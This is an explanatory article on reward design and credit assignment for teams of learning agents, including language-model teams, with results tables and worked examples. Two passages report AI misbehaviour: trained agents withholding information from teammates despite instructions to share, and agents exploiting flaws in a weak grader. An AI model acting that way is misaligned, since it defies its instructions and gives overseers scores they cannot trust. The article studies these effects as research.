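| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 85% |
| Team reward | 93% | 90% |
| Individual reward | 13% | 91% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 35% | not tested |
| Team reward without messages | not tested | 70% |

In the number task, individual rewards taught agents to withhold their numbers. As training went on, more agents checked what their teammates had sent before sharing their own number, and by the end many didn't share it at all. An agent's number helped only its teammates, so it lost no reward by waiting for the others to share first, and once every agent waited, there were no numbers to read. Training followed the reward the agents actually received, even though their instructions asked them to share and told them that the whole team received the same reward. That statement was false for these agents because Jha and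 colleagues used the same prompt for both kinds of training.

The team reward had the opposite effect. Early in training, about half the teams contained an agent that never sent its number. Teams whose agents each announced their number once to everybody succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages, so training reinforced announcements. By the end, about 80% of teams used exactly one announcement per agent, and almost no agent checked its messages before sending its own number. Imitation worked less well, perhaps because it copied everything successful teams did, including redundant messages, and made no use of failed attempts.

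In the maze, the difference between team and individual rewards was not statistically significant. Jha and colleagues explain that each agent could reach the exit alone and use its teammates' reports to do so, so no agent had a reason to stop communicating. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the search ended as soon as one agent found the exit, and under individual reward only that agent was rewarded. A helpful report could therefore let a teammate get there first. The agents had also learned to send reports by imitation before reinforcement learning began, and reinforcement learning raised their success by only about five points under either reward. With longer training, they might have stopped sending reports. The result does show that cooperation can survive 200 training updates under individual rewards when agents start out cooperating and the conflict between them is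 weak.

Messages themselves clearly helped in the maze. All agents saw the doors in the same order, so agents that could not communicate tended to start with the same door, and they did much worse when the exit was behind the third one. Agents that could communicate claimed different branches and did about equally well wherever the exit was. They also did somewhat better than four agents trained and run separately, a control known as best-of-N, though at this team size the difference was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Without the initial imitation, teams trained with the team reward solved only 14% of the mazes, about the same as separate agents, so a suitable incentive did not make up for a model that could barely search.

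Jha and colleagues also tested the trained models in larger teams. With eight agents, the model trained with the team reward solved the number task more than twenty times as often as the one trained by imitation, but every method struggled with sixteen. One reason is that larger teams have more chances for error. If each number reaches a given agent correctly 95% of the time, that agent collects all the numbers about 86% of the time in a team of four and about 46% in a team of sixteen.

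The study covers two simple tasks and small models, with only one training run per condition. The six test runs show how much a trained model's score varies, but not how much retraining would change the model. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 93% and 13%, especially since the messages show how it came about, but chance could easily hide or produce a difference of a few points in the maze. Jha and colleagues recommend the team reward when designers don't know a task's structure in advance, because it worked in both tasks.

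### Mixing the two rewards

Designers can also give each agent a mix of both rewards. Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, tried this with routers that divide internet traffic among several paths. The goal was to keep the busiest link in the network as far below capacity as possible. A global reward depended on that link, and Mao and colleagues warned that this reward could produce "lazy" routers. A local reward depended only on the links attached to a router, which could make the routers "selfish". They also tried a wider local reward that covered every link a router's traffic could reach.

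They trained each version ten times on each of three networks and counted the runs that converged, meaning that training settled on a stable solution:

| Reward | Simple network | Medium network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Own links | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Reachable links | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Global + own links | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Global + reachable links | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Global + own links, fading | 7 | 7 | 6 |
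| Global + reachable links, fading | 9 | 9 | 5 |

In the last two versions, the weight on the local reward shrank during training, so the routers ended up optimizing mainly for the global goal. With only ten runs, a difference between three and five successes means little, but one between three and nine is harder to attribute to chance. When routers rewarded only for their own links failed to converge, the problem was usually at two links further along the path. A router could send too much traffic towards those links without affecting its own reward.

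Training converged more often with mixed rewards, but the resulting routing was not always better. On the medium network, the reward for reachable links alone gave the best result, with the busiest link at 62% of capacity, compared with about 73% for the fading version of the same reward. The fading versions also needed careful tuning. Mao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary.

The best-known system to mix the two rewards is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. Five copies of one neural network each controlled a hero on a team of five. Some rewards went to the whole team, such as 5 for winning, while others went to a single hero, such as 0.006 for each unit of gold it collected. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined each hero's reward with the team's average by means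 of a weight they called *team spirit*, written τ:

rᵢ = (1 − τ) × ρᵢ + τ × ρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero i has earned and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes. Suppose one hero collects 100 gold, worth 0.6, while the others earn nothing. With τ = 0, it keeps all 0.6. With τ = 0.5, it receives 0.36 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.12. This equal split does not cause the free-riding in Holmstrom's partnership, because the heroes share penalties as well as gains.

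The same formula shows how much sharing it takes to overcome selfishness. In the example that opened this section, sending information costs 0.02 and gives the partner 0.5. Its effect on the sender's mixed reward is

−0.02 × (1 − τ) + 0.24 × τ

This is positive once τ exceeds about 0.08. In a team of five where the message helps only one teammate, τ has to exceed about 0.17. So a small weight on the team is enough when the helper gives up little and the teammate gains a lot. But if the helper gave up 0.4 and one teammate still gained 0.5, a team of five would need τ above about 0.95. With a low weight, agents won't make sacrifices that benefit the team only slightly.

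Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, since only the team's success mattered. But they found that a lower value gave each hero a clearer signal while it was still learning to fight and move, so they started with a low team spirit and raised it later. In a smaller experiment on early training, τ = 0 worked best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. They expected τ = 1 to work best later, but the experiment stopped well short of the skill level that beat the champions. The victory is weak evidence for team spirit, because the system also depended on an enormous amount of computation and many other design choices that the researchers did not have the resources to test separately.

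A team reward does not always slow learning, even at the start of training. Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021), in *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, trained pairs of agents to play Space Invaders, in which both players shoot at the same aliens. Agents that learned independently did no worse when they received the pair's total than when each received only its own points. However, the game was an easy case because each agent had only one teammate to add noise, the players did not need to coordinate, and both used the same network, trained on both players' experience.

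With more agents, the designer can also choose how many of them share a reward. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) analyses a task in which an agent must visit one place to unlock a reward that any agent can then collect at another. An agent on its own receives nothing when it unlocks the reward, but one that shares rewards may receive part of what a teammate is collecting at that moment, which makes unlocking easier to learn. A larger team makes it more likely that some teammate is collecting, but each agent's reward then depends less on its own behaviour, and in a large enough team hardly at all. Several small teams that each share a reward can therefore do better than one large team, even when all the agents would benefit from working together.

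## Paying each agent for the difference it makes

The more agents share a reward, the harder it is for each one to learn what its own work adds. Suppose each of N agents adds a random amount to the team's result, independently of the others and with a standard deviation of 1. One agent has to choose between two actions, and the better one adds 0.5 more on average. It tries each action n times and compares the average team results. Independent variances add, so a single team result has a variance of N, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2N/n). For the true difference of 0.5 to be twice that error, n has to be 32N. An agent on its own needs 32 attempts with each action, an agent in a team of ten needs 320, and one in a team of a hundred needs 3,200.

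Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, derive the same linear growth in noise for teams that act in turn and share one advantage. The group-relative advantage does not remove this noise, because the group average it subtracts is the same for every attempt, however well the teammates did. A better baseline would rise and fall with what the teammates did in each attempt, leaving mostly the agent's own effect.

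### The difference reward

A *difference reward* is the team's result minus what the result would have been without the agent. Write G(a, b) for the team's result when the agent takes action a and its teammates take actions b, and G(∅, b) for the result when the agent is absent. The difference reward is then

D(a) = G(a, b) − G(∅, b)

If the agent switches from a to a′ while its teammates carry on as before, the term for its absence cancels:

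D(a′) − D(a) = [G(a′, b) − G(∅, b)] − [G(a, b) − G(∅, b)] = G(a′, b) − G(a, b)

When an agent changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the team's result. This makes it an *aligned individual reward*, one that rises exactly when the agent's change of action raises the team's result. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the approach at NASA around 1999. They called aligned rewards "factored" and named this reward the "wonderful life utility" after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, in which a man sees what his town would be like if he had never been born.

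Suppose three rovers can survey three sites, A, B and C, worth 10, 6 and 4 points. A site counts once, however many rovers survey it. Rovers 1 and 2 are both at A and rover 3 is at B, so the team has 16 points. Without rover 2, rover 1 would still survey A and the total would still be 16, so rover 2's difference reward is 0. If rover 2 goes to C instead, the total is 20. Without rover 2 it would be 16, so rover 2's difference reward is 4. Rover 2 therefore learns to move to C, which raises the team's total by 4 points.

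The designer can replace the agent's action with any fixed default instead of removing the agent, because the subtracted term still doesn't depend on what the agent chose. If the default for rover 2 is "survey C", its difference reward is −4 at A and 0 at C, so moving from A to C still raises its reward by 4.

### Alignment and learnability

The team reward is aligned too, since it also rises by 4 when rover 2 moves. The trouble is that it varies for reasons that have nothing to do with rover 2. Suppose rover 3 breaks down on some days, so that nobody surveys B:

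| Rover 2's reward | At A, rover 3 working | At C, rover 3 working | At A, rover 3 broken | At C, rover 3 broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team total | 16 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| Value of its own site | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Difference reward | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If rover 2's reward is the team total, it might receive 16 at A one day and 14 at C the next, which makes C look worse. The value of its own site is a perfectly steady reward but favours the wrong site, because it does not account for rover 1. The difference reward is just as steady here and favours the right site.

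Tumer and Wolpert call this steadiness *learnability* in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. Learnability measures how strongly a reward responds to the agent's own choice compared with how much it varies for other reasons. They note that, in general, a reward can't be both fully aligned and completely free of teammates' influence. For example, what rover 2 adds at A depends on whether rover 1 is there, so a reward that never changed with rover 1's position could not reflect rover 2's contribution. If rover 3 sometimes went to C instead of breaking down, rover 2's difference reward at C would vary as well.

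Subtracting any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action keeps a reward aligned, so a designer can look for the quantity that removes the most noise and makes the reward easiest to learn from. Under mild approximations, Tumer and Wolpert find that this quantity is the team's average result over the agent's possible actions, with its teammates' actions held fixed. They call the resulting reward the "aristocrat utility". If rover 2 chooses A and C equally often, the average is 18, so its reward is −2 at A and +2 at C.

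These rewards were tested on a selection problem. Each of 100 agents controlled a measuring device with a fixed error and decided whether to include it, and the errors of the included devices had to average nearly zero. Over 200 rounds, agents with the aristocrat utility did best, followed by a simple search that kept any improvement it found. Agents with the team reward had difficulty learning and did worst. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat utility outperformed the search by a factor of up to twenty. The problem suits this approach unusually well, since each agent makes one yes-or-no choice and the result is known at once.

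Difference rewards can also need less information than a team reward. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* points out that in a large network, a team reward requires telling every router the whole network's throughput at each step. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) notes that when a team's result is a sum of separate values, as it is for the rovers, an agent's difference reward is the value of whatever it alone secures. A rover then needs to know only whether a teammate is at the same site.

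Alignment covers only changes made by one agent at a time. Rovers 1 and 2 each earn 0 at A, and each would earn 4 if it alone moved to C. If both leave in the same update, no rover surveys A and the total falls to 10. Tumer and Wolpert reduced this kind of disruption by letting only a few agents start learning at each step. Alignment also doesn't prevent a team from settling at a local optimum that it could improve on only if several agents moved together.

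### Why a fair share can be a poor incentive

It may seem unfair that rovers 1 and 2 both earn nothing while the team collects 10 points for their site. The *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games, divides a team's result in a way that many people would find fairer. Imagine that the agents join the team one by one, and credit each agent with what it adds when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all possible orders. As a formula, for agent i in a team of n,

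φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S runs over every group of teammates that could have joined before agent i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the result the group would achieve alone. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before agent i.

When rovers 1 and 2 are both at site A, rover 2 joins before rover 1 in half of the possible orders and adds 10, and in the other half it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 5, and so is rover 1's. Rover 3 gets 6 for site B. If rover 2 moves to site C, it gets 4 because it is the only rover there.

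A rover with this reward stays at A, because 5 is more than 4. Rover 1 has no reason to move either, and rover 3 does best at B, so the team is in equilibrium with 16 points when it could have 20. Shapley values always add up to what the team produces, the same constraint that prevented Holmstrom's partners from working efficiently. Difference rewards don't have to add up to the team's total, and here they come to 6 before rover 2 moves and 20 afterwards.

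The Shapley value is a reasonable way to divide a result that already exists, but an incentive has to reflect how the result would change if the agent acted differently. Splitting the credit for A between the two rovers hides the fact that one of them is redundant. Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A team of ten agents has 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, and each may need its own simulation. Computing difference rewards for all ten agents takes only ten simulations beyond the original run.

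### When one agent alone achieves nothing

Now suppose a site counts only if two rovers observe it at once. Rover 1 drives to A while the others stay at base. The team's total is 0 with or without rover 1, so rover 1's difference reward is 0. It would also get 0 at B, C or base, so the reward gives it nothing to learn from, even though going to A is half of the best available plan. The reward is still perfectly aligned, since it correctly reflects that no change by rover 1 alone can raise the team's total.

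*D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer, 2016) adds imagined copies of the agent at its own position and bases the agent's reward on how much they would improve the team's result. With one copy, rover 1 earns 10 at A, 6 at B and 4 at C, so it learns to go to A and wait there. Once a real partner arrives, removing rover 1 would lose 10 points, so the ordinary difference reward takes over. The method tries different numbers of copies until the reward is no longer zero. It also calculates the ordinary difference reward and uses whichever is higher.

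D++ outperformed both the team reward and the ordinary difference reward in simulated exploration with 12 robots and 10 points of interest, each needing either three or six observers. It also outperformed both in teams of nine robots of different types, where a point of interest needed robots of each type.

Imagined partners make an agent's reward less aligned with the team's. Suppose rover 1 and rover 2 are waiting alone at separate sites, each site worth 10 points. Each rover earns 10 because of its imagined partner, although the team has earned nothing. If rover 2 joined rover 1, the team's total would rise from 0 to 10, but rover 2's reward would stay at 10, so it has no incentive to go. D++ therefore works best for getting agents to places where they might meet. Other methods deal more directly with actions that are valuable only in combination.

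### Estimating what would have happened

Every difference reward depends on what would have happened if the agent had been absent or acted differently. For the rovers, this can be calculated with simple arithmetic. For air traffic, Tumer and Adrian Agogino found it by running their simulator once more for each agent. But many tasks have no simulator that can return to an exact moment and continue differently.

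*Counterfactual Multiagent Policy Gradients* (2018) introduced a method called COMA that replaces the extra simulations with predictions. During training, a neural network called a critic, which has information about the whole team, learns to predict the return Q(a, b) when the agent takes action a and its teammates take actions b. The agent's credit is

A(a) = Q(a, b) − Σ π(a′) × Q(a′, b)

The sum runs over every action a′ the agent could have taken, and π(a′) is the probability its policy gives to each. This is the aristocrat utility with predictions in place of real results. The designer also doesn't have to choose a default action. With a perfect critic and equal probabilities, rover 2 would again receive −2 at A and +2 at C.

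The quality of this credit depends on the critic. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) tested the credit against real counterfactuals, using a simulation in which four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft fight a fire that spreads at random across a grid. Moghaddasi could save any moment, including the state of the random number generator, and replay it with one agent's work removed. An agent's difference reward was the burning that its water or firebreak prevented in that step.

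Both versions had to use the same random numbers. Otherwise the fire would also have spread differently by chance, and that difference would have been much larger than the effect of one crew. With separate random numbers, the variance of the credit was 934 times larger, and in 47% of the estimates an agent appeared to have made the fire worse, which is impossible under the simulator's rules.

Moghaddasi trained eight teams with each kind of reward, using the same learning algorithm, and scored them by how long each part of the map burned on average, as a percentage of the maximum:

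| Reward | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |
| Number of cells treated at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |

The difference reward beat each alternative in all eight paired runs. It did even better after Moghaddasi changed two of the simulator's rules, scoring 11.3% against 21.2% for the shared reward (lower is better). The reward for treating cells near the fire helped less because agents received it even when their work was useless or duplicated a teammate's.

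The four critics that Moghaddasi examined most closely did well on the usual test, explaining more than 90% of the variation in the team's returns. But the credit they assigned to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large, depending on how many replays the comparison used. Each critic also ranked the twenty possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, although their equipment differs greatly. A critic can predict returns well from the state of the fire without learning what any one agent's action changes. In each situation, its training data include only the outcome of the action the agent took, so it has to estimate the outcomes of the other nineteen from other situations.

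These results come from one simulator and one researcher's version of COMA. Half of the policies trained on the critic's credit had stopped learning because of a limit on their outputs, but removing that limit did not help. An earlier comparison by Castellini and others also found that exact difference rewards outperformed COMA. The replayed reward covers only one step, so it doesn't solve the separate problem of spreading credit over a long task. A crew earns little for digging a firebreak that stops the fire much later, and in a fire that Moghaddasi examined in detail, the crews preferred to spray water at the fire's edge.

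### Teams of language models that act in turn

The proof of alignment held the teammates' actions fixed while one agent's action changed. In a chain of language models, changing one agent's message can change what later agents do, because they read it. A planner's only contribution may be to change what the coder does next. Each action is also an entire message, so there are too many alternatives to list and a method can only sample them.

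Deshmukh and colleagues' method, COSAC, estimates how later agents would have reacted to a different action. After a batch of attempts, it fits a simple model in which each agent's action adds a certain amount to the team's reward. It then samples other actions an agent could have taken, along with the later agents' responses, and uses the model to predict the rewards. If a planner's outline is worth 0.1 more than its usual outlines and leads the coder to an approach worth 0.3 more than usual, the planner's credit is 0.4. For free text, COSAC groups messages with similar meanings and treats each group as one action.

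COSAC needs no extra calls to the real scorer, which matters when scoring means running a robot or paying for a large model. However, the agents must generate extra text. In the coding test below, COSAC sampled four continuations per agent for each attempt.

Deshmukh and colleagues tested COSAC on artificial tasks where they could calculate the correct credit. Its benefit depended on team size, as expected from the argument about noise. With two agents, a shared group-relative advantage did slightly better than COSAC. With ten agents, COSAC's reward during training fell short of the best possible by an average of 0.102, compared with 0.125 for the shared advantage.

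The tests with language models were small. Four copies of a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered ten science questions in turn and earned the reward by agreeing on the correct answer. The average reward during training was 0.72 with COSAC and 0.66 with the shared advantage. When the reward depended on whether each copy answered correctly, COSAC again learned a little faster, but the shared advantage finished with a slightly higher score.

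In a coding team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser, COSAC reduced the shortfall by 61% over ten programming tasks. That figure depends heavily on one task, which accounted for 81% of the gain in average reward. Without it, the reduction was 24%. The overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs. COSAC may speed up learning, but these tests provide little evidence that it produces a better team by the end of training.

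The additive model is also a strong assumption. Deshmukh and colleagues tested a game in which the reward depended only on whether two agents' choices were both odd or both even. A model with a separate term for each agent explained 18% of the variation in new rewards, while one with a term for each pair of actions explained 64%. The coding test also used pair terms. Adding terms for larger groups quickly becomes impractical.

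### Running the alternative

Unlike robots, language models can often be rewound. If the record of a conversation contains everything that later agents will read, restoring the record restores the situation. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called C3, which goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes another message from the same agent, lets the rest of the team finish and scores the actual result. In Zhang's survey, which runs to May 2026, C3 was the only method that explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for single messages.

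Suppose a planner writes two plans for the same problem and a solver makes four attempts with each. If three attempts succeed with one plan and one succeeds with the other, the plans' average scores are 0.75 and 0.25, so their credits are +0.5 and −0.5. C3 also compares the four attempts that used the same plan with each other. It only compares messages written from the same prompt, so a tester isn't penalized for being given a bad program to test.

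Chen and colleagues trained a pair of agents this way, using a 4-billion-parameter model. With answers limited to 512 tokens, agents trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 74.5% for a shared group-relative advantage and 69.3% for a method with a learned critic. These are averages over five training runs, and the gap between C3 and the shared advantage is much larger than the variation between runs. On GSM8K, an easier set of math problems, C3 and the shared advantage both scored 93.4%.

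C3 can require less computation than ordinary training. Writing two plans and four solutions to each takes ten messages, while eight separate attempts by the pair take sixteen. In a test with longer answers, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than the method with a critic. It also improved on the starting model by 2.3 points, compared with 1.2 for the critic method, but that comparison is based on only one trained model per method.

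Real continuations also gave better estimates of credit than predictions did. Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using four continuations of each, then compared that ranking with one based on sixteen new continuations. The correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same data. This agrees with the wildfire results, although the tasks have little in common.

C3's scores are less reliable in longer chains. With the models held fixed, Chen and colleagues split the continuations for a team's opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for a chain of two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten, which is no better than chance. The noise in the scores roughly doubled between two agents and ten, but the correlation fell mainly because the opening message hardly affected the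 final answer in the longest chain. More continuations would help but take more compute. The training results cover only pairs, so it's unclear how well C3 would train a larger team.

C3 also fails if something outside the record affects what happens next. An agent that has sent an email or changed a live database cannot simply return to an earlier point. Each continuation also needs a real score. When Deshmukh and colleagues gave every method the same number of calls to the scorer, C3 used so many on replays that it did worse than a shared advantage. C3 therefore suits tasks like mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no resources, and COSAC makes more sense when each score requires a lot of them.

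### Removing an agent from the team

Another option is to leave an agent out and see whether the team still succeeds. This takes less computation than the Shapley value, which requires going through every possible group of agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this approach.

But deleting a message can put later agents in a situation they rarely encounter. A solver that always receives a plan may do badly when the plan is blank, which makes even a mediocre planner look essential. Chen and colleagues show that more samples do not reduce this error, and that it is the same for every message the agent might have sent at that point. The ranking of those messages therefore stays correct, but credit is no longer comparable between agents.

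*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies removal to a system in which a planner assigns searches and calculations to workers. Its method, SHARP, is named after the Shapley value, but the credit it gives each worker is a difference reward, the team's score minus the score with that worker's contribution masked. In the rover example, rover 2 would get 0 at A, whereas the Shapley value gives it 5, so SHARP's approximation creates better incentives than the Shapley value itself. Each worker's full reward gives equal weight to this credit and the team's score, and adds a small bonus for valid tool calls.

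SHARP averaged 32.6% accuracy over four sets of research questions, compared with 30.8% for the best competing system, which gave all agents the team's result. Most of the improvement came from one set, where accuracy rose from 47.0% to 50.8%. That set had only 200 test questions, so the gain is seven or eight more correct answers. The extra evaluations roughly doubled training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

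By SHARP's own measure, about 13% of the workers' contributions helped the trained team, 4% harmed it, and the rest made no difference. Some of the rest were surely unnecessary, but a contribution can also score zero for other reasons. If two workers find the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero, like the two rovers at A. Masking one worker's report also leaves the other reports unchanged. Suppose one worker finds a person's name and another uses it to look up a date of birth. With the name masked, the planner can still read the date and answer correctly, so the worker that made the search possible gets no credit. Running the later steps again, as C3 does, would avoid this mistake.

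All these methods credit an agent with its effect on the team's measured score, so in theory an agent can still earn credit by exploiting a flaw in the measure. However, in a 2026 Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, Park found that counterfactual credit reduced the gap between a weak grader's scores and the true pass rate on 50 programming problems to 0.03, compared with 0.25 under a shared reward.

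## Actions that pay only when taken together

A team can have the right measure of success, no conflict of interest and accurate credit for every agent, and still settle on a mediocre way of working. This happens when the best plan requires two agents to change their behaviour at the same moment, and either one does worse by changing alone. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied the problem with a small example called the climbing game. Two agents each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same reward:

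| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 chooses C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, when both agents choose A. But at the start of training they act more or less at random. Against a random partner, agent 1 averages −6.3 with A, −5.7 with B and 1.7 with C. Agent 2 averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 for the same actions. Both therefore drift towards C, and they earn 5 when both choose it.

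From there they improve one at a time. If agent 1 switches to B while agent 2 stays with C, the reward rises to 6. If agent 2 then switches to B as well, it rises to 7. The pair is now in equilibrium, 4 points short of the best result, because neither agent can gain by changing alone. If either one tries A, the reward falls to −30. If one goes back to C, the reward falls to 0 for agent 1's move or 6 for agent 2's.

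Occasional exploration does not move the agents from B to A. Suppose agent 2 chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Agent 1 then averages 41p − 30 with A and 7 − 37p with B, so A is better only if p is above about 0.47. If agent 2 tries A one time in twenty, p is only 0.05, and agent 1 does better with B. Difference rewards don't help either, because an agent that switches to A alone lowers the team's result by 37.

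Claus and Boutilier proved that simple learners of this kind almost surely reach an equilibrium if they keep exploring, but less and less often. The proof does not guarantee that they reach the best equilibrium, and the outcomes with rewards of 7 and 11 are both equilibria here. In a related game, larger penalties for mismatched actions made the learners less likely to find the best result.

Letting agents observe each other's actions does not necessarily solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that did this and learned a separate value for each joint action. These agents could learn that A with A was worth 11, but they did little better because they still chose actions by their average results, weighted by how often their partner had chosen each action in the past. These averages were much the same as before. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*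 (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about neural networks. A critic given both agents' actions can learn the value of the best pair, but on average each agent's policy receives the same update as it would from a critic given only that agent's actions.

*Relative overgeneralisation* occurs when agents settle on a safe, mediocre action because the best joint action looks bad while their partners still act unpredictably.

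### Judging an action by its best result

One remedy is to ignore the partner's mistakes. If agent 1 scores each action by the highest reward it has ever received for that action, A scores 11, B scores 7 and C scores 5. For agent 2 the scores are 11, 7 and 6, so both choose A.

*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applies a version of this idea to methods that adjust policies directly. In a repeated climbing game, the optimistic method earned an average return of 275, which corresponds to 11 points in each of 25 rounds. The three other methods compared earned 150 or 175, which corresponds to 6 or 7 points per round.

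But an optimistic agent cannot tell whether a high reward came from a good action or from luck. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a climbing game in which agents that choose B together earn 14 or 0 with equal probability. The average is still 7, but the best result is now 14, so optimistic agents prefer B.

Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, tried to get the benefits of both approaches. Their agents begin by ignoring most rewards that are lower than expected, because the partner is probably still making mistakes. As an agent repeats an action, it counts more of that action's low rewards, so its estimate gradually becomes an ordinary average. Across twelve games, this method was in the top group more often than any of its six competitors, but none of the methods completely solved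 a climbing game in which every reward was random. The agents have to become less lenient after their partners have improved but before they mistake lucky rewards for evidence of a good action, and they can't tell from the rewards when to do so.

### Learning one value per agent

Another approach, called *value decomposition*, is to train the agents together so that they learn the value of joint actions, but in a form that lets each agent act alone afterwards. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) introduced the simplest version in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (VDN). They had found that a single controller for two agents often learned to use only one of them. They compare this to a football team in which the weaker player learns to stop shooting because that player's shots lower the score.

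VDN gives each agent its own network, which scores that agent's actions, and assumes that the scores add up to the team's expected return:

Q_team = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here Q₁(h₁, a₁) is the score of action a₁ for agent 1, given its history h₁. Each training update has four steps:

1. Take a recorded moment, with every agent's history and action and the team reward that followed.
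2. Add up the scores of the chosen actions to get a prediction.
3. Compare it with the reward received plus the discounted value of the best actions at the next moment.
4. Adjust all the networks together to shrink the difference.

No agent needs an individual reward. Suppose agent 1 adds 3 points when it works and agent 2 adds 2, so the team earns 0, 2, 3 or 5 points, depending on who works. The sum of the agents' scores can match all four totals only if working scores 3 more than idling for agent 1 and 2 more for agent 2, so the networks learn each agent's contribution from the team's results. After training, each agent takes its highest-scoring action. Because the predicted team total is the sum of the agents' scores, these choices maximize it.

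Addition fails when the value of one agent's action depends on another's. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a game that takes two steps. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe game, which pays 7 whatever the agents do, and this one:

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
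| Agent 1 chooses A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1 chooses B | 1 | 8 |

If the value of each pair of actions is the sum of two scores, one per agent, the two diagonals of this table must have equal totals. The actual totals are 8 and 2, so no such sum can fit the table exactly. If the agents try all four pairs equally often, the closest additive fit gives 6.5 for the pair that is worth 8. VDN learned almost exactly that value. Its agents had no trouble coordinating in the second game, but because VDN undervalued that game, they chose the safe one and earned 7.

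Rashid and colleagues' own method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a second network that mixes the agents' scores. The mixing can be nonlinear and can depend on the full state of the environment, which is available during training. The only restriction is that raising one agent's score must never lower the team's value:

∂Q_team / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX allows only non-negative weights in its mixing network, so raising one agent's score never lowers the team value. Agents can therefore act alone, because if each picks its own highest-scoring action, no other combination of actions can have a higher team value. The mixing network is unnecessary after training. In the two-step game, QMIX learned the correct value of 8 and chose the better second-step game.

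### Where both forms fail

Under either form, each agent has a single ranking of its actions, and that ranking can't depend on what its teammates are doing at the same moment. But in the climbing game, agent 1's best action is A if agent 2 chooses A, and B if agent 2 chooses B. VDN and QMIX therefore cannot represent the game correctly, no matter how long they train or how large their networks are.

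If the agents try all nine pairs of actions equally often, VDN's closest additive fit gives −9.2 for the pair that earns 11 and 8.8 for the pair that earns 5. Each agent then picks C, as it would have done without value decomposition.

In *MAVEN*, Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) found a similar error in QMIX using a less punishing game. Choosing A together earned 10.4, while choosing C together earned 10. QMIX estimated these values at 6.08 and 11.87, so it ranked C above A. Their analysis also implies that, with a fixed training time, more random exploration can make the best joint action harder for QMIX to learn, even though it usually helps a single agent find a better action eventually. This happens because the network can't represent that action's true value alongside the bad results of nearby mismatches.

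A wrong value does not always produce a wrong choice. If the corner worth 0 in the table above were worth 2, QMIX could no longer represent the game, but it would still pick the pair worth 8. The limit also applies only when agents must choose simultaneously. If a survey robot can see a teammate already in position on the crater's rim, it can use that observation in its history to value the descent correctly.

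Later methods relax the restriction in different ways, but each has a drawback:

- QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value alongside a simple sum, and uses constraints to make the two agree on the best action. Mahajan and colleagues point out that the exact version needs a constraint for every state and joint action. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions in every state. The practical version only approximates the constraints, and it did poorly in complex games.
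- *ConcaveQ* (2023) uses a mixing function that need not rise with each agent's score. The agents' individual best actions no longer add up to the best joint action, so the method has to search for it step by step during training, and it trains a separate policy network for each agent to use afterwards.
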